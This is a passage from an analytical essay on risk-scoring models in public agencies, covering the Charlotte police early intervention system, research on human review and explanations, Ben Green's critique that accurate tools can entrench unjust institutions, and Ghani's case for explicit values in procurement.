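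The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was more favorable to using data to find police misconduct than its position on predictive policing might suggest. In a 2016 joint statement quoted in Chicago Booth Review, it and 16 other organizations said that police should be at least as eager to use data to look for misconduct as to look for crime. They reasoned that offering an officer more training puts nobody's life at risk. This reasoning is similar to Ghani's distinction between scores that lead to help and scores that lead to punishment.

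The ACLU's support was conditional. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst there, told the magazine that officers deserve the same protection from unfair algorithms as anyone else, and that a human should review every decision. Whether the Charlotte model is fair is still an open question. Carton and colleagues used officers' demographics as inputs but reported errors only for the force as a whole, so their results can't show whether the model wrongly flagged Black officers, for instance, more often than white ones.

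### What the captain does with the list

Charlotte has more human review than most agencies that use risk scores. The system went live in November 2017, after Kerr Putney, then the police chief, had held back because he lacked "confidence in the formula" (Bullock 2016). Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *The Evolution of Early Intervention Systems (EIS)* explains that the model runs every day and a captain reviews the 5% of officers with the highest risk, about 95 people. The captain either dismisses a flag or sends it to the officer's supervisor, who assesses the officer and recommends what to do. The recommendation then goes up the chain of command for approval and back to the captain. Mark Santaniello, the captain who received the list each month, told Bloomberg News that he applied "some reason to it".

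The reviewers do not seem to accept every flag. Govlaunch, a site that collects local government projects, reports that ten of the 27 officers the system flagged at one stage needed no intervention. Nobody has published what happened to those ten afterwards, so it is unclear whether the reviewers corrected the model or overlooked a warning.

Experiments on human review have had mixed results. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to fail if released before trial. People who saw a model's estimate still predicted less accurately than the model did alone, and they could not tell how accurate they or the model had been. They also responded to the estimate differently by race, raising their own estimates for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones. The participants were not judges, and their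 answers did not affect real defendants.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied real decisions by staff at a child welfare hotline, who used risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could also see details of the call and other records, which probably helped them notice the errors.

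Charlotte's captain is more like the hotline staff, since a supervisor knows things about an officer that no database contains. Naveed and colleagues therefore guessed that supervisors would beat the model at the very top and bottom of the ranking, where cases are clearest, and that the model would do better in the middle. If they are right, a review of the top 5% uses the model where it adds least. The department can also ask for a list of officers whose rank has changed sharply, which may be a better use of the model.

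The Charlotte system was also designed to learn from its reviewers. When a supervisor rejects a flag and the officer has no adverse event, the system gives more weight to the supervisor's judgment in future and less to the model's prediction. This is sensible if the records are accurate, but supervisors also help decide whether an officer's conduct was justified, which determines whether it counts as an adverse event. A lenient supervisor could dismiss a flag, later excuse the officer's use of force, and have their judgment given more weight as a result.

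Many policies treat human review as a safeguard without evidence that it works. Green examined 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect, and that the promise of review lets agencies adopt faulty tools and then blame the reviewer. Bloomberg News observed that nobody in Charlotte can attribute a particular decision to the software, because it only supplies information. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before it starts.

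One of the faults in Charlotte supports his emphasis on the institution. Some of the data feeding the model stopped updating, and about two months later the model began to give strange results. A captain reading one officer's file at a time could easily miss this kind of failure. The team added automatic checks on the data, and the department made specific staff responsible for the system.

Explanations are another common remedy, and Charlotte's reviewers see the main factors behind each officer's rank. Ghani, with Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and others, tested whether explanations improve decisions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). Professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases with and without several popular kinds of explanation. The researchers found no evidence that the explanations helped, although an earlier,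 less realistic study of the same task had suggested that they did. Fraud review differs from police supervision, but the result gives little reason to assume that a list of risk factors improves the captain's judgement.

Charlotte's police department could test that judgement directly, because its system stores supervisors' decisions on each flag. It could check how often officers whose flags supervisors dismissed later had a serious incident, and have someone outside the chain of command rule on those incidents. Naveed and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such records would show the supervisors' mistakes as well as the model's.

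## Whether better prediction legitimizes the institutions that use it

Ben Green argues that a fair and accurate tool can make an unjust institution look sound and so reduce the pressure to change it. He would still object if a police department corrected its records, audited its model and checked its supervisors' decisions. Green is one of the few critics who discuss Ghani's projects specifically, and he has worked in the program himself. According to a speaker's biography, Response-ability.tech's *Ben Green*, he developed a machine learning system to support urban revitalization in Memphis while at the Data Science for Social Good fellowship. He now teaches at the University of Michigan, and Tech Policy Press' *Ben Green* mentions a second book, *Algorithmic Realism*, about data science practices that promote social justice.

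### Green's argument

In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) borrows a definition of politics as "who gets what, when, how". A system that ranks people for help or punishment helps determine who gets what, so the people who build it are engaged in politics even if they think of themselves as engineers. Green argues that trying to stay neutral doesn't change this, because a neutral engineer accepts whatever goals the institution already has.

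Many data scientists reply that imperfect tools still improve society incrementally, and that nobody should let the perfect be the enemy of the good. Green takes this reply seriously, but he thinks its supporters rarely explain what they mean by "good". The label "social good" therefore covers projects with opposing aims. One research center at the University of Southern California proposed to study "adversarial groups" such as ISIS and ended up classifying gang crimes in Los Angeles, using police gang data that Green calls notoriously biased. Many residents of the affected neighborhoods would call that a harm. Green argues that when nobody has to define the good, the values of powerful groups tend to prevail.

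He also objects that accuracy and efficiency measure how well an institution does its present job, not whether it should be doing that job. He compares pursuing them to a greedy algorithm, a search method that always takes the best next step. It climbs the nearest hill and stops at the top, even if a much higher hill is across the valley.

Bail is Green's main example of how a good tool could do harm. Courts that use cash bail keep people in jail because they can't pay, and many reformers proposed instead using risk scores to decide whom to detain. Even a perfectly fair and accurate score would leave pretrial detention in place and could make it look scientific. Officials could take credit for the reform while ignoring or blocking larger ones. Green would rather end both cash bail and pretrial detention, and he cites a 2018 poll in which 46% of US voters supported ending cash bail and 24%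 opposed it. He concludes that a model should be compared with other possible reforms, not only with current practice.

Green bases this on a distinction that the social philosopher André Gorz drew in 1967. Reformist reforms aim only for what is practical within an existing system, while non-reformist reforms are based on what people need and the changes required to meet those needs. Either kind can be a small step, but they differ in where they lead. Prison abolitionists use a similar test, supporting changes that reduce or replace imprisonment and opposing those that only make it more humane.

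Green shows how a tool could entrench an unjust practice, but he doesn't measure how often that happens. In a later version of his paper, he notes that the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted risk scores, rejected them in February 2020. He presents this as proof that the promise of risk scores was false. It also shows that a reform group can change its mind after years of backing them.

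### What Green says about Ghani's projects

Green is much kinder to Ghani's work than one might expect from his general argument. He cites the Charlotte and Johnson County papers as examples of projects meant to improve police accountability and offer alternatives to jail, and contrasts them with software that helps police predict crimes. In a footnote, he cites the fellowship's projects as evidence that work for social good "can be productive". He also suggests the fellowship as a model for training students.

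He praises the Johnson County team for choosing to work with social services instead of the police, a choice he thinks can change how people think about responding to disorder. The Charlotte project interests him because police usually collect data on the public, and this project applied the same methods to the police.

Green's book *The Smart Enough City* (MIT Press, 2019) also presents Johnson County as a good example. It proposes a "limited tech test," in which cities consider whether a change would still be innovative and desirable if they could get the same results without the new technology. Green thinks Johnson County passes because it first changed its services for people with mental illness and then used machine learning to make them more effective. He made a similar point to StateScoop about policing software, asking why a city that knows where crime will happen doesn't improve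 those neighborhoods with social services. The outlet offered Johnson County as an example, although the county's model ranks people rather than places.

Green's praise for the machine learning went beyond the evidence, since the field trial only began in 2019 and did not compare the model with a simpler list. The county passes his test, but mainly because offering care to people who have been in jail is worthwhile no matter how staff choose them.

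The Charlotte system fits his argument less well. Gorz held that structural reform always creates new centers of democratic power, and this system created none. The police department decides what counts as misconduct, keeps the scores and chooses what to do about them. By Gorz's definition, the system is a reformist reform, even though it monitors police officers.

Green worries that data scientists who choose worthy problems still shape other people's lives without answering to them, and this concern applies to both projects. The Charlotte researchers consulted officers, but to meet Green's standard they would also have to give a say to the residents those officers police.

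### The reply from current practice

Ghani and his co-authors usually compare a model with what an agency does now. An agency that can help only 100 people already chooses them somehow, perhaps poorly. In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues explain, people reach the mental health center through referrals, mental health workers who follow up on police and ambulance calls, or screening in jail. Whether someone gets a referral depends partly on who is around them. If a model would choose more accurately and more fairly, rejecting it leaves people with the worse method.

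Saleiro, Ghani and colleagues made the broadest version of this case in their paper on the Aequitas audit tool. They compared models with existing methods in three policy areas and concluded that many of the models were biased, but that the existing methods were usually much more biased.

| Policy area | Existing method | Reported gain from the model | Evidence on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Ranking people by how often they had recent contact with the justice system | Precision of 73%, compared with 43% | A statement that the old method was more biased, without figures |
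| HIV care | Rules written to imitate a clinician's judgement | 20% to 50% better | Error rates for both methods, by sex and race |
| Policing | The department's early intervention system | 10% to 15% more correct flags and a 40% lower false positive rate | Figures for the model only |

The gain in criminal justice is large. On a list of 150 people, it means about 45 more who went on to have a new case or booking. The evidence on fairness is much weaker. The main fairness measure, the false omission rate, is almost uninformative about a method when the list is this short, so it can't show that the old method was much more biased. The researchers also report that the old method did worse when they compared how often each group's selections were wrong. That comparison could be informative, but only about 15 of the people on the model's list were white, too few for it to be reliable.

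The HIV project tried to identify patients likely to drop out of care at a clinic with about 1,600 patients. Under the clinician-style rules, 10% of the men who were not selected dropped out, compared with 6.4% of the women. With the model, these rates fell to 8.9% and 5.7%, but the rate for men was still 1.56 times the rate for women. The racial gap shrank, with white patients' rate falling from 1.39 times that of African American patients to 1.19 times. As in Johnson County, the rules imitated an expert, and nobody measured the choices real clinicians made.

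Saleiro and colleagues don't name the police department, but its system went live in November 2017, as Charlotte's did. They found that the model's flags were wrong more often for divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, for African American officers. This partly answers the question about race that the 2016 Charlotte paper left open. But without these figures for the old system, the policing project can't support the claim that existing methods are more biased. Some of the policing project's other figures are identical to those for the criminal justice project, apparently by mistake.

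The three projects provide good evidence that the models were more accurate than the methods they were meant to replace. Only the HIV project has figures showing that its model was also fairer, and that improvement was partial.

### What a better list leaves out

More accurate predictions don't necessarily improve anyone's life. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and their co-authors argued this in a 2023 paper against what they call predictive optimization, the use of predictions about individuals to make decisions about them. They examined eight prominent systems, none of them Ghani's. They argue that knowing who is likely to have a bad outcome is different from knowing what would prevent it, and that developers should be responsible for showing that such a system does no harm.

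Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied another system that was not Ghani's, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which schools had used for years. Using almost a decade of data, they found that the scores accurately sorted students by dropout risk. To see whether the warnings helped, they compared students just on either side of the cutoff for a high-risk label, much as Ghani's team had planned to do with police officers. The label may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

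Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin could direct help just as efficiently by looking at schools and districts, without scoring individual students. Where students go to school accounts for so much of their risk of dropping out that individual scores add little. If that is right, the choice is between buying a better list of students and giving more to the schools where many drop out. Testing the model only against an older list leaves out the second option.

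Johnson County may be different, because people at risk of jail might not be concentrated in a few places. But the comparison with current practice leaves out important choices there too. Outreach may keep about four in every 100 high-risk people out of jail, and the model probably accounts for only a fraction of those four, because it is only slightly better than a simple count of recent bookings.

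More intensive help for fewer people might achieve more than phone calls. Rodolfa and colleagues describe Forensic Assertive Community Treatment, which gives close, individual care to people with severe mental illness and a history of arrests. In a randomized trial of 134 people, those who received it had fewer jail bookings and days in the hospital than those who received ordinary treatment. Another trial, in Rochester, New York, found strong effects on convictions and time in jail. These programs cost far more per person than a phone call, so they may not be a better use of the same money. A county could also use a model to choose who gets a place in such a program, but comparing two call lists doesn't show whether the county should spend its money on calls.

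The bookings the model predicts include those on bench warrants, which courts generally issue when someone misses a court date. The current approach is to predict who is likely to be jailed, for this or other reasons, and offer them help. A county could instead stop jailing people for missed court dates in minor cases, so that those bookings would not need predicting. Green has this kind of alternative in mind, and it would also benefit people who never appear on a priority list.

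Ghani's position is strongest for the staff who have to make this month's calls. A mental health center can't rewrite the rules on warrants, and its workers need some way to decide whom to phone first. Waiting for a larger reform would help none of the people they might call. But this is a case for using the model within a fixed budget and fixed rules, and Green objects that data scientists too readily treat both as fixed.

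### Ghani's case for explicit values

Ghani told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in September 2023 that algorithms are "neither inherently biased or unbiased". According to the hearing record, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), he said that building a system involves hundreds or even thousands of choices, and that agencies too often leave the values behind those choices to the developer. He wanted governments to state their goals explicitly in the contract and require vendors to show that they had met those goals.

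Much of this is close to Green's view. Ghani said that agencies often buy AI without defining the problem, asking whether AI is the right tool, or including the people it will affect. He called for giving those communities a meaningful role from the start. He also wanted people to know when AI has informed a decision about them and to be able to challenge it, much as banks must give reasons for refusing a loan.

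Ghani proposed several kinds of audit that go well beyond measuring a model's errors by race. One would examine whether the system had the right values, and another would check how the vendor had built it to serve them. Once the system was in use, auditors would study how it changed people's decisions and what happened as a result. He estimated that about 80% of a contract's requirements could be standard, but the values would have to come from each policy area. A service might aim to improve lives or to save money, and someone has to decide what to do when those aims conflict.

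The Johnson County preprint shows how easily that step can be overlooked. Its list of aims ends with an editorial note, with Ghani's first name on it, to add "equity and ethics goals", including how to weigh efficiency and cost savings against helping people. The note was still there in September 2025, years after the trial had ended, although the project did have a fairness goal, since the team compared recall across racial groups.

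Ghani and Green still start from different assumptions. Ghani told the senators that he believed AI could benefit every federal, state and local agency, while Green says there should be no starting presumption that machine learning is an appropriate solution. A values audit could in principle show that an agency should drop a practice, but this is unlikely if the agency writes the questions, because few institutions seek out advice to stop what they are doing. Community involvement would help only if residents could reject the project as well as comment on its design.

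As an example from his police work, Ghani also told the senators that contracts for early intervention systems covered whether the software was running and people could log in, when they should have covered whether it reduced police shootings. His own system has not yet been shown to achieve this kind of result, since his team never managed to link it to a fall in complaints or misconduct.

### Systemic problems and bad apples

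Minneapolis comes closest to a real example of what Green fears. After police killed George Floyd in 2020, the city council moved ahead with a proposal to dismantle the police department. The police chief, Medaria Arradondo, proposed his own changes, including working with Benchmark Analytics. Bloomberg News reported that the company's chief executive, Ron Huberman, blamed police violence mostly on a few "bad apples" rather than on training or systemic policy failures. If he is right, a department needs a better way to find those officers, but a city that believed him would also have less reason to change anything else.

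Ghani told Bloomberg News that his technology improved on earlier systems, but he also said, "This is not the way to solve systemic issues in policing."

With that remark, Ghani concedes much of Green's argument. He accepts that finding risky officers is no substitute for changing how a department works, which undercuts anyone who would sell the software as police reform. Green also claims that such a tool can stand in the way of reform, and Ghani's remark doesn't address that. The Minneapolis case can't settle it either, because the city's deal with Benchmark stalled when the original funding plan fell through. The city never found out whether having the software would have weakened the case for larger changes.
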